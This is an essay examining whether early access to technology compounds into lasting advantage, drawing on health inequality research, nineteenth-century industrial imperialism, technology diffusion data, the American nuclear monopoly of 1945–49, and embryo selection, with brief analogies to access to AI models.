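In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin wrongly argued that lower-class Americans were no longer more likely to fall ill than anyone else. Better sanitation, vaccination and medical care had removed most of the old reasons for the difference, but new ones had replaced them, as *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (Link and Phelan, 1995) explains. Before the 1960s, for instance, there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more than richer ones. That difference emerged as people learned of the dangers and the better-off were more likely to quit.

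Link and Phelan call social and economic status a "fundamental cause" of disease. People of higher status have more money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful connections, which they can use to protect themselves against almost any threat to their health. Someone with money could move away from a cholera outbreak in the nineteenth century and can pay for a heart specialist today. While new diseases, discoveries and treatments keep appearing, removing one link between status and disease doesn't remove the association for long. The theory predicts that if medicine stopped changing, the gap would shrink as each remaining link disappeared.

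If the theory is right, status should help much less against diseases that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) reviews several tests of this prediction. Death rates differed more by status for preventable causes such as lung cancer than for causes such as brain cancer, which doctors could do little to prevent. A study of 53 types of cancer found larger racial differences in survival where treatment worked well. *Health Inequality, Education and Medical Innovation* (Lleras-Muney and Glied) found that mortality differed more by education for diseases that had seen more medical innovation.

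These results also suggest that poverty affects health. Illness does reduce some people's income, but that alone would not easily explain why the gap is larger for diseases that doctors can treat.

The theory explains why an advantage lasts, but doesn't show that it grows. Phelan and colleagues report that people of the lowest status typically have two to three times the death risk of those at the top, and that inequalities of a similar size have existed since at least the early nineteenth century. In the simple model of a lead, this looks like reinvestment and diffusion roughly cancelling out. Each treatment spreads, but by then the better-off have started using another. Membership in Project Glasswing worked similarly, since it gave access to one new model after another.

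The inverse equity hypothesis describes how inequality changes as a single treatment or service spreads. In *Explaining trends in inequities*, Victora, Vaughan and colleagues (2000) proposed that new health programmes reach richer people first, so inequality rises at first. It falls only later, when the rich have little left to gain and the poor get better access. Three Brazilian datasets on child health were consistent with this. Some inequalities rose and others fell over time, while the health of both rich and poor improved.

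*The Inverse Equity Hypothesis* (Victora, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) was a much larger test, using 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries to see which women gave birth in a health facility. The gap between rich and poor was widest where about half of births took place in a facility. Below that level, the richest fifth of families had moved ahead of everyone else. Above 60%, the poorest fifth usually lagged behind everyone else.

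Arithmetic makes this pattern likely. If rich and poor families follow the same S-shaped path from 0% to 100% coverage, with the poor a fixed number of years behind, the gap is largest in the middle, where the path is steepest. It disappears at the top because coverage can't exceed 100%.

Ethiopia shows the early part of this path, according to figures in *Levels, Trends, and Inequalities in Using Institutional Delivery Services*. Between its earliest and latest surveys, the share of births in a health facility rose from 0.8% to 13.9% among the poorest families and from 22.9% to 77.5% among the richest. The gap grew from 22 to 64 percentage points, so inequality rose in absolute terms. It fell in relative terms, because the richest went from being 29 times as likely as the poorest to use a facility to less than six times as likely.

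Brazil shows the later stage, when the poorest catch up. *Coverage and equity in reproductive and maternal health interventions in Brazil* found that between 1986 and 2013 the share of births in a health facility rose by an average of 1.29 percentage points a year among the poorest fifth, and by only 0.03 points among the richest fifth, who were already close to 100%. The hypothesis gives much less reason to expect catching up where there is no such ceiling, as with the number of AI agents a company can use.

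### Can better health itself compound?

Besides lengthening life, good health can let people study, work and save. Harsha Thirumurthy, Joshua Graff Zivin and Markus Goldstein (2008) found that within six months of starting treatment, HIV patients in western Kenya were 20% more likely to be working and worked 35% more hours a week. Parents who can work again can also keep their children in school, and those children may later earn more. If early patients used the extra income to get the next treatment first, their advantage could compound.

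The effect is real, but treatment mostly restores earnings lost to illness. Suppose two neighbours with HIV could each earn $2,000 a year if healthy, and one starts treatment eight years before the other. If the second can't work until she is treated, the first earns $16,000 more over those years. Once both are healthy they earn the same, and the first stays ahead only through what she has saved or spent on her children's education. That lead would keep growing in proportion only if she got a better return on it than other people get on their savings.

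This example assumes that the second neighbour survives. If she dies, no later fall in price can make up for the delay, and her children may also lose their schooling. A temporary gap in access can therefore cause permanent inequality between families, even if the family that got the drug first does nothing to hold the other back.

The same is true between countries. Fewer than 1% of Americans had HIV, so treating them early added little to American wealth or power. In parts of southern Africa, more than a tenth of adults were infected, and many parents, teachers and workers died because of the delay in treatment. The gap between rich and poor countries grew because the poor ones lost so much.

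Statins give even less reason to expect compounding. Most people who take them are middle-aged or older, have finished their education and have few working years left. Better health in childhood is more likely to affect schooling and earnings, so unequal access to children's health care could matter for longer, though the effects would still take a generation to build up. A drug that greatly extended working life could also have larger effects.

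As with AI, owning the technology was much more likely to bring a compounding advantage than using it, because a drug company could spend its profits on developing the next medicine. But a patent holder has to publish how the invention works, and the exclusive right normally ends after 20 years. Cipla's chemists could copy the pills well before then because Indian law allowed it. An AI developer doesn't have to publish its model's weights, and there is no set date after which others may use them.

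## Industrial technology, empire and catch-up since 1800

The first countries to industrialise gained both wealth and power over others, whereas early users of costly medicines gained health but very little power. For about a century, a few of the early industrial countries ruled much of the rest of the world. Comin and Mestieri (2017) report in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. No other case offers stronger evidence that a head start can compound. The great colonial empires had mostly gone by 1975, but the income gap remained.

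### The tools of conquest

In *The Tools of Empire*, Headrick (1981) groups the technologies by function. Steamboats and quinine let Europeans travel inland, new guns let small forces defeat large armies, and faster communications helped governments run distant territories.

Steamboats could carry guns upriver against the wind and current. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an earlier article by Headrick, calls them a major factor in Britain's victory over China in the Opium War of 1839–42. Steamboats alone could not open up Africa to Europeans, because malaria and other diseases often killed more than half of those on early expeditions. Travellers who took quinine daily were far more likely to survive, and they were taking it decades before anyone knew that mosquitoes carried malaria.

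Until the 1830s, British soldiers used a musket much like the one their army had carried in 1704. Over the next fifty years, European armies adopted rifled barrels, then rifles that loaded at the breech instead of the muzzle, and finally the Maxim machine gun. A soldier with a modern rifle could hit a target almost half a mile away in any weather, according to CCCOnline's *Technology*, a college textbook. Telegraph cables also let governments direct these forces quickly. In the 1830s a letter from London took months to reach India, but by the 1870s a telegram could arrive within a day.

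Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. The second figure includes former colonies in the Americas (daviddarling.info, *imperialism in the 19th century*), so it overstates what European governments ruled. Their empires still grew fast. The economist J. A. Hobson estimated in his chapter *The Measure of Imperialism* that Britain added about 3.75 million square miles, roughly the area of the United States, in the fifteen years from about 1884. By 1909 the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land and had about 444 million inhabitants.

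### Omdurman, 1898

On 2 September 1898, the British general Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Mahdist state, which had ruled most of Sudan since the 1880s, outside Omdurman on the Nile. Kitchener had 8,200 British soldiers and 17,600 Egyptians and Sudanese, against a Mahdist army estimated at between 35,000 and more than 50,000. Most of the Mahdist soldiers carried spears, swords or antique rifles, according to HistoryNet, and they charged across open ground. The British artillery opened fire at 3,000 yards, and those who got closer came within range of Maxim guns. About 12,000 Mahdists died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's soldiers.

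Guns were only part of the reason Kitchener defeated the Mahdists. Two-thirds of his soldiers came from Egypt and Sudan, and a new railway across the desert carried his supplies. The Mahdists also attacked head-on, the tactic most vulnerable to machine guns. *Imperialism and War Technology* counts such attacks as a major reason why African and Asian armies lost, and notes that guerrillas and groups with European weapons were very hard to defeat.

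Britain's motives show how one conquest could lead to another. Britain wanted to protect the Suez Canal, its short route to India, and to keep France out of the region, according to History Today's *Battle of Omdurman*. It valued the canal because of India and Egypt because of the canal, and it fought for Sudan because Egypt depended on the Nile. Each step enlarged the empire and added frontiers that Britain had to pay to defend.

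### Did conquest feed industry?

For the advantage to compound, each gain had to help produce the next. Industry would supply cheap weapons, ships and railways, and the tax revenue to pay for an army. The army would win territory, which would provide raw materials and customers, and the profits would pay for more industry.

Quinine is one example of this loop. It comes from the bark of the cinchona tree, which is native to the Andes. British and Dutch collectors took seeds from South America to plant in Asian colonies, and by the early twentieth century Dutch-ruled Java grew most of the world's supply. Colonies were thus producing the medicine that helped Europeans conquer and govern colonies. The colonial powers also slowed the spread of their technology. They tried to keep the newest guns from Africans and Asians, and in the Brussels Act of 1890 they agreed to restrict arms sales across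 most of Africa. In the simple model of a lead, the plantations raised *f*, the rate of reinvestment, and the arms restrictions lowered *d*, the rate of diffusion.

Historians disagree about where the loop began. Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that the Industrial Revolution does not explain the conquests. Europeans already controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, when industry had barely begun to change warfare, which supports his view. In his account, European rulers fought one another so often, and for such valuable prizes, that they taxed heavily and kept improving their gunpowder weapons. China collected much less tax and worried mainly about nomads, so it invested less consistently in such weapons.

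Eloranta (2016), reviewing Hoffman's book, finds most of this persuasive. He is less sure of Hoffman's suggestion that military spending also helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. Civilian industry may learn from weapons makers, but an army also takes money and workers that civilian industry could have used.

The two accounts are compatible if Europe's military lead came first and industry greatly extended it. Europeans conquered most of Africa only after 1880, when they had quinine, steamboats and breech-loading rifles. In a later book, according to a review in Connections, Headrick calls steam power, medicine and weapons "necessary but not sufficient" for Western success.

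The return from colonies to industry is the weakest part of the loop. India was the largest foreign market for British cotton cloth before the First World War, so some manufacturers gained. But some of the territories taken after 1870 hardly repaid the cost of running them, according to a brief encyclopaedia entry on daviddarling.info that gives no supporting accounts. Hobson argued that the new empire enriched a small group of investors and contractors at the nation's expense. If he was right, the advantage may have compounded for that group even when it didn't for Britain.

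The list of countries that grew rich also suggests that a country could industrialise and prosper without colonies. Comin and Mestieri class 17 countries as Western, including Switzerland, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Austria, none of which had much of an overseas empire. Spain and Portugal, which once had two of the largest, are not among the 17. Empire may still have added to European wealth, since even countries without colonies could buy colonial cotton and sell to colonial powers.

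A colony could lose far more than its ruler gained. Machine-made British cloth put many Indian hand spinners and weavers out of work, and the British government had little reason to protect Indian industry with tariffs. Later attempts to industrialise were harder because machinery had become more complex and factories more expensive to start.

### Japan copied and Ethiopia bought

In 1853 American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived to make Japan open its ports, and treaties soon limited the tariffs Japan could charge. After 1868 its new Meiji government set out to copy the technology that had given foreigners this power. It sent senior ministers to America and Europe for almost two years and hired thousands of foreign engineers, teachers and officers. It also built model factories, such as the Tomioka silk mill, which opened in 1872 with French machinery. Japanese graduates replaced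 the expensive foreigners as they learned the work. By 1880 the army had a breech-loading rifle designed and made in Japan.

Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, although the battleships it used against Russia were still built in British shipyards. It destroyed a Russian fleet about fifty years after it had submitted to a foreign fleet. Copying foreign technology ended Japan's weakness but did not make the world much more equal, because Japan used its new strength to take Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910.

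Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia relied on imported modern weapons, including tens of thousands of rifles. Some of the rifles came from Italy, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. The Italian text of an 1889 treaty gave Italy a protectorate over Ethiopia but the Ethiopian text didn't, and the dispute led to war. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, an Ethiopian army of at least 73,000 met an Italian-led force of no more than 18,000. The Italian side lost about 6,000 dead and almost 3,900 prisoners, together more than half of its soldiers, and Ethiopia kept its independence.

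Both the Ethiopians' numbers and their rifles mattered. But the two sides' deaths were roughly equal, with between 3,900 and 7,000 Ethiopians killed, whereas at Omdurman two years later the ratio was 250 to one. Having weapons of the same generation had removed most of the Europeans' battlefield advantage.

The weapons Ethiopia had bought protected it only temporarily. In 1935 Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas, which Ethiopia had no industry to match, and occupied the country until 1941. Ethiopia still needed foreign sellers for newer weapons, whereas Japan had learned to make each new generation itself. A company that rents its AI from a frontier developer is closer to Ethiopia's position than to Japan's.

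### Technology arrived sooner, but poor countries used less of it

Comin and Mestieri tracked civilian technology over the same two centuries. They studied 25 major inventions in 139 countries, from the mule spindle of 1779, a machine for spinning cotton, to the internet, which they date to 1983. The data measure either a country's output from a technology, such as tons of steel, or its stock of equipment, such as the number of computers.

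Comin and Mestieri used the shape of a technology's growth curve in each country to estimate when it arrived and how much the country used it in the long run. After a technology arrives, its use grows quickly and then more slowly, along a curve that looks much the same everywhere. Later arrival moves the whole curve to the right, and lower long-run use moves it down. The point at which growth slows shows roughly when the technology arrived, even if nobody recorded its first use. They also allowed for richer countries demanding more of most things, and kept only the estimates that were plausible and precise, about 65% of the total.

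The average adoption lag was 42 years, but it shrank over time, and faster outside the West. The gap in intensity of use, however, widened. The fitted trends give these typical values for a technology invented at the start and end of the period.

| Year of invention | Adoption lag in Western countries | Adoption lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, compared with the West |
|---|---|---|---|
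| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 24% |

The extra wait outside the West therefore fell from about 42 years to about three, while relative use fell by more than half. Individual technologies vary widely around the trend in use, so the 24% is only a rough guide to any one technology.

Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a model of economic growth to estimate their effect on income. In the model, the income gap between Western and other countries grew 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap grew about 3.9-fold by their calculation, so differences in the spread of technology account for roughly 75% of the increase. Long adoption lags produced about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and unequal use produced all of it in the twentieth. If the gap in use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income gap in 2000 would have been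 almost the same as in 1820.

The West gained its lead without explosive growth. Between 1820 and 2000, income per person grew by 1.61% a year in the typical Western country and 0.86% elsewhere. Over 180 years, that difference multiplied the ratio of Western to non-Western income by 3.8. In the model, Western growth leveled off at about 2% a year by 1900. The gap grew because other countries started decades later and then used each new technology less.

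Comin and Mestieri show how the income gap grew, but they don't try to explain why technology use diverged, so their study doesn't settle the argument over empire. Colonial rule could be one reason, since a government that served foreign interests might build a railway to a port and neglect schools. Other reasons could be a lack of credit, poor roads or local interest groups that kept a technology out.

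Comin and Mestieri also follow the economic historian Angus Maddison in counting Japan as Western. This puts the most successful early imitator among the leaders and makes the followers look less able to catch up. But when they grouped countries by income or continent instead, their model still tracked actual growth well. Another weakness is that their income results assume 25 inventions can represent all the technology of two centuries.

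### Mobile phones and the internet

Digital technology has spread very quickly to almost every country. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the telephone took an average of 49 years to reach a country, the mobile phone 14 and the internet 6. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, published by the United Nations agency WIPO, says that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release.

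It is less clear whether people in poorer countries now use digital technology as much as people in rich ones. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) repeated Comin and Mestieri's analysis with six more technologies, including electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They also found that the gap in use had widened for inventions made before 1990. It had narrowed for the mobile networks, the only later inventions in their data. They put use in developing countries at 110% of the advanced countries' level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G.

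In *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* (Menéndez, Fink and Raffo, 2026), the same economists present these scores as evidence that developing countries have overtaken rich ones in using mobile technology. But the scores count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they have a phone, so they show that coverage has converged but not that use has. The average across all countries was only about 43% of the advanced countries' level for mobile phones and about 44% for the internet.

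More than 96% of the world's people live within range of mobile broadband, according to *Measuring digital development* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Yet ITU estimates that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, so at least 1.8 billion of them had a network within reach and did not use it. Connection quality also varies. Many low-income countries still rely mainly on 3G, and in 2023 only 12% of Africans had access to 5G, compared with 74% of Europeans.

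Sometimes a basic version of a technology is enough. Kenya's M-Pesa lets people send money by text message from almost any mobile phone, and it gave farmers access to financial services before most of them had a good internet connection.

### What limited the lead

Britain industrialized first, but the United States overtook it in manufacturing before 1900 and Germany did so before 1914. Both bought or copied British machines, hired people who knew how to run them, and protected their industries with tariffs. Most colonies had no government of their own to set such tariffs.

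In the First World War the leading powers turned their weapons on one another, and machine guns slaughtered their soldiers as they had slaughtered Mahdist soldiers. The Second World War left Britain, France and the Netherlands deep in debt, and Japan's victories in 1942 showed people in South-East Asia that European rulers could lose. Independence movements now had mass support and often modern rifles, so holding a colony cost far more than it had in the 1890s. Between 1945 and 1975 nearly all the large colonies became independent.

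Political control ended within a generation, after two world wars and many struggles for independence. Incomes changed much more slowly. A new government could set its own tariffs and school policy, but it still had few engineers, little capital and poor roads. The ability to build on other people's inventions also remains unequal. WIPO finds that inventors in India take 11 years on average to reuse the idea behind a breakthrough invention that originated in India, compared with three years for inventors in the United States.

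A poor country can nevertheless grow faster than a rich one, because it can adopt in a few years what the leaders took decades to invent. Japan did this again after 1945, and South Korea and Taiwan followed. China's income per person grew by about 8% a year for four decades after its reforms began in 1978. If the leaders grow at 2% a year, a country growing at 8% halves the ratio of their income to its own about every 12 years. According to Menéndez and colleagues, growth rates in rich and poor countries have converged since the 1990s. They suggest that digital technology may have helped, but say the link needs more study.

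Inequality between countries is still very large. In 2000, average income in the richest fifth of countries was 27.5 times that in the poorest fifth, according to historical data used by Comin and Mestieri. Today income per person in the United States, adjusted for prices, is about three times China's and more than fifteen times the average in sub-Saharan Africa. If the United States grew at 2% a year, a country with a fifteenth of its income would catch up in about 47 years by growing at 8% a year, but would need almost 280 years at 3%.

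## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Several rival European powers had the weapons that built the colonial empires, but for four years after the Second World War only the United States had atomic bombs. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 29 August 1949. Of all the leads in modern history, this was probably the one most likely to become a decisive strategic advantage. Yet the United States did not dominate the Soviet Union or stop it from arming. It had few bombs, it expected a rival to take longer to catch up, and President Truman did not want to start another war.

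### Few bombs and few ways to deliver them

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994) gives the official number of American bombs in each year. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces American intelligence analysts' predictions about the first Soviet bomb.

| Year | American bombs | Latest American forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
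|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | None yet |
| 1946 | 9 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | The same, repeated five days before the Soviet test |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers than the official count, including 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949. Both are well below the 400 or so that the armed forces would have needed to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The official count did not pass 400 until 1951.

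The bombs were not ready to use, either. On 3 April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had just taken over the programme from the army, gave Truman a paper on the stockpile. For secrecy, the number of bombs was left blank and he was told the figure aloud. He read that "None of these bombs is assembled." According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, the civilian assembly teams had broken up and the soldiers who would replace them had not finished training. Plutonium production was in trouble too. The graphite in the three reactors had expanded and bent the tubes that held the uranium, so the army had shut down the oldest reactor and the other two were running at reduced power.

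Only a few dozen American bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet cities and return. In May 1949 a committee of officers from all three services assessed a planned attack on 70 Soviet urban areas over about 30 days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). Assuming that every bomb reached its target, the committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, though the Soviets could repair the damage. It concluded that the attack would not make the government surrender or seriously hinder a rapid Soviet advance into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, and that most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight.

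Harmon and colleagues still wanted the United States to use atomic bombs early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. But they, like Soviet planners, expected the bomb to help win a long war. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that in the first five years neither side's planners thought it could win a world war by itself.

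### Why the monopoly lasted only four years

Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and put his security chief Lavrentiy Beria in charge. The war had devastated the country, but as a dictator Stalin could give the project whatever labour and materials it needed. According to Holloway, the Soviet government first aimed to test a bomb around the start of 1948. The test took place 20 months later than that, but almost four years before the date the Americans had thought most probable.

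Spying helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb, passed on detailed descriptions of the design dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was a near copy, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive in Washington, estimates that spying saved a year or two. By that estimate, the Soviet test would otherwise have come between August 1950 and August 1951, and the monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four. British intelligence, which did not know about Fuchs, had forecast January 1951.

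The bombing of Hiroshima revealed another valuable secret, that an atomic bomb would work. The Americans had spent heavily on several methods without knowing whether any would succeed. Stalin could commit his country to an enormous expense knowing that a bomb was possible, and his scientists could start with a proven design. The US government also published a general account of its project within days of the bombings.

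The United States did try to block the Soviet Union. Together with Britain, it bought up the foreign supply of high-grade uranium ore, and from 1946 it restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium, much as governments now restrict exports of AI chips. The Soviets managed with poor ore from the Urals and elsewhere, which often contained only 1% or 2% uranium, compared with at least 50% in the best American supplies. German scientists also helped them.

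American analysts put too much trust in the blockade. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year, and only uranium refining could use as much as the Soviets were receiving. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts gave more weight to prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union did not have that much ore.

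An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test on 3 September 1949. Burr found that on 20 September, while scientists were confirming what the dust meant, a CIA office issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later. The CIA director then told Congress that the forecast had been wrong by only a few months, which is true only if one counts from the earliest date his analysts had considered possible.

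### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing bombs destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto, and the negotiations failed.

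Military History Online argues that the plan was not altruistic, because the Americans expected to lose their monopoly within five years anyway and the plan would have kept the United States the only nuclear power. This is too harsh about the plan's final stage, in which the United States would also have disarmed, but it is fair about the years before that, when the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop work on a bomb while the Americans kept theirs. Even after the United States disarmed, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build one.

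Each side asked the other to take the first risk. A more generous offer might not have worked either, since Stalin's crash programme was already ten months old when Baruch presented his plan.

### The case for threatening or starting a war

If the Soviet Union refused international control, the United States could have tried to impose it by force. Supporters of this idea reasoned that the longer a war was delayed, the more destructive it would be. They thought a war fought while only one side had atomic bombs would be terrible, but that the world could survive it and the winner could set up a world government strong enough to prevent another.

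The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument, which people have often misreported. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviewed more than a dozen of his public statements from 1945 to 1948. Russell never publicly called for an immediate, unprovoked attack. In December 1947 he proposed that an alliance of Western countries invite the Soviet Union to join on set terms and threaten war if it refused. He thought the Soviets would probably give in. By May 1948 he still supported the threat but no longer expected them to give in, writing in a private letter, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

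Perkins sees a large moral difference between planning a war and making a threat one expects to succeed. The philosopher Douglas Lackey had argued in 1984 that this difference almost disappears when the threat demands that a country give up its sovereignty, because no government was likely to do so. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialist system. Even so, Stalin would hardly have seen this as a small concession. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he replied that it was "entirely true", according to The Spectator (1996). His public statements in the 1940s had been less blunt.

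The evidence is thinner for John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and advised the armed forces. *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in Life magazine, reports that after the war he urged the United States to build stronger atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. It also quotes his most famous remark on the subject: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair dates the remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended, and does not name anyone who heard it. Von Neumann probably did favour preventive war, but the quotation is poor evidence of what he said before August 1949.

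The idea also had supporters in the military. The military historian Gentile finds that it became widespread among those planning for atomic war, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of striking first. Some of the most outspoken calls for it came in 1950, after the Soviet test. Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's five atomic "nests" in a week if ordered to, according to History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006). The air force suspended him.

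Official war plans are weaker evidence of intent. Harmon and colleagues, who worked from the plan code-named Trojan itself, describe it as a response to a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States. Perkins, citing a later book, describes it as a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

### Why Truman did not do it

An American attack before 1949 would have started a long war without permanently preventing a Soviet bomb. Harmon and colleagues thought the damage to industry would be temporary, so the United States would have had to invade and occupy the largest country in the world to stop it from rebuilding. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have taken much of Western Europe. In 1950, Time's *Background For War* made the same objection to a preventive war, arguing that Western Europe would be worth more to the Soviets than every target the Americans could bomb. It also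 estimated that the Soviets probably had between 10 and 60 bombs, which was almost certainly too high.

Waiting also seemed to carry little risk. American analysts expected several more years of monopoly, and the CIA kept advising that the Soviets were unlikely to attack the West. The diplomat George Kennan argued that patient resistance could contain the Soviet Union until it changed from within. A leader who believed this had little reason to kill millions of people in a country that had been an ally until 1945. Holloway writes that Truman defended his decision to bomb Japan but did not want to use the weapon again.

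Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. He came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin seems to have responded to American pressure by conceding less. He feared that any compromise would look like weakness and invite more demands, so his diplomats took a hard line from the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviets more careful about war and more stubborn in negotiations.

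The monopoly did bring the United States one lasting gain. It gave American leaders the confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe. The alliance still exists more than 75 years after the monopoly ended.

If the monopoly had been holding Stalin back, he should have become bolder once it ended. Burr thinks he did, and that the Soviet bomb encouraged him to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China. Holloway's explanation fits the timing better, because the Politburo was still telling North Korea not to attack almost four weeks after the Soviet test, and by the end of 1949 the Soviets had enough plutonium for only three bombs, including the one they had tested.

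### Did restraint depend on luck?

An optimist could conclude from this case that monopolies of power are hard to keep and that their holders show restraint, but the United States may have held back only because it had few bombs and happened to have Truman as president.

The American nuclear monopoly supports the optimistic view that a leader's technology will spread, at least to determined great powers. The United States had secrecy, a blockade and the best uranium ore, but its monopoly lasted only four years. It tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable design three years later. Britain, France and China all had atomic bombs by 1964. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so the technology has spread to those that could afford a large programme and chose to pursue one.

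The years just after the monopoly are a better test of restraint, because the United States then had many more bombs, with 438 in 1951 and 1,169 in 1953. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful they could deliver at the end of 1951, and did not make them in quantity until 1953. American troops were fighting in Korea, and from late 1950 they were losing ground to China. A small stockpile can't explain why the United States did not use the bomb in those years.

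There were other practical obstacles to using nuclear weapons in Korea. American officials who studied the question found few good targets there and feared that bombing China would widen the war. Allies objected strongly, and the British prime minister flew to Washington in December 1950 after Truman seemed to suggest that he might use the bomb. It also mattered who was president, because Dwight Eisenhower was clearly more willing than Truman to use nuclear weapons, although he never did. He told his advisers in February 1953 that they should consider using smaller atomic weapons in Korea, and he later complained about the taboo against them.

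The United States continued to show restraint after its stockpile grew and a new president took office, which counts against the simplest version of the pessimist's view. But this evidence comes from the choices of two elected leaders in one country, both of whom had strong practical reasons to hold back. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done with a four-year monopoly, or what Truman would have done if he had had a thousand bombs and could have won a war with them in a week.

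### The first five nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the early lead permanent in one respect, because it recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Italian diplomats complained at the time that the treaty was unequal. China first tested a device a little over two years before the deadline. India first tested one in 1974, so it can't join as a nuclear-weapon state. The same five countries' permanent seats on the UN Security Council date from 1945 and did not come from having the bomb.

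In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), a fact sheet from NNSA, the agency that maintains the weapons. NNSA later reported that the stockpile had fallen to 3,748 by September 2023. That is 88% below the peak but still more than 20 times what the United States had when its monopoly ended.

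The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not give the five recognised nuclear-weapon states a monopoly. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built their own weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But most countries have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, partly because the treaty also protects them from nuclear-armed neighbours. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Any amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states, so each can block changes to rules that favour it.

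## Embryo selection and longer life: advantages that could pass down or never end

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and Truman left office less than four years after it ended. Embryo selection and longer life could give people advantages that last much longer. Parents who choose embryos for their genes could give their children an advantage that those children partly pass on. A treatment that greatly slowed ageing could let one person keep a fortune or an office far longer than anyone can now. Embryo selection is already on sale, but its effects are small and would fade within a few generations unless a family kept buying it. A treatment that slowed ageing this much could do more to concentrate power, but none exists.

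### How embryo selection works

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for extra chromosomes and for diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Intelligence and height are harder to predict because they depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A typical variant that increases height adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026). A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of these variants to predict a trait. Parents can have each embryo scored and choose the one that scores highest.

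The usual measure of a score's accuracy is *R*², the share of the differences between people that it predicts. Embryos from the same parents are genetically similar, so their scores have only half the variance found in the general population. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is therefore

gain = *e*ₙ × *σ* × √(*R*²/2)

where *σ* is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ, and *e*ₙ is the average best of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution. That average is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. With ten embryos and an *R*² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

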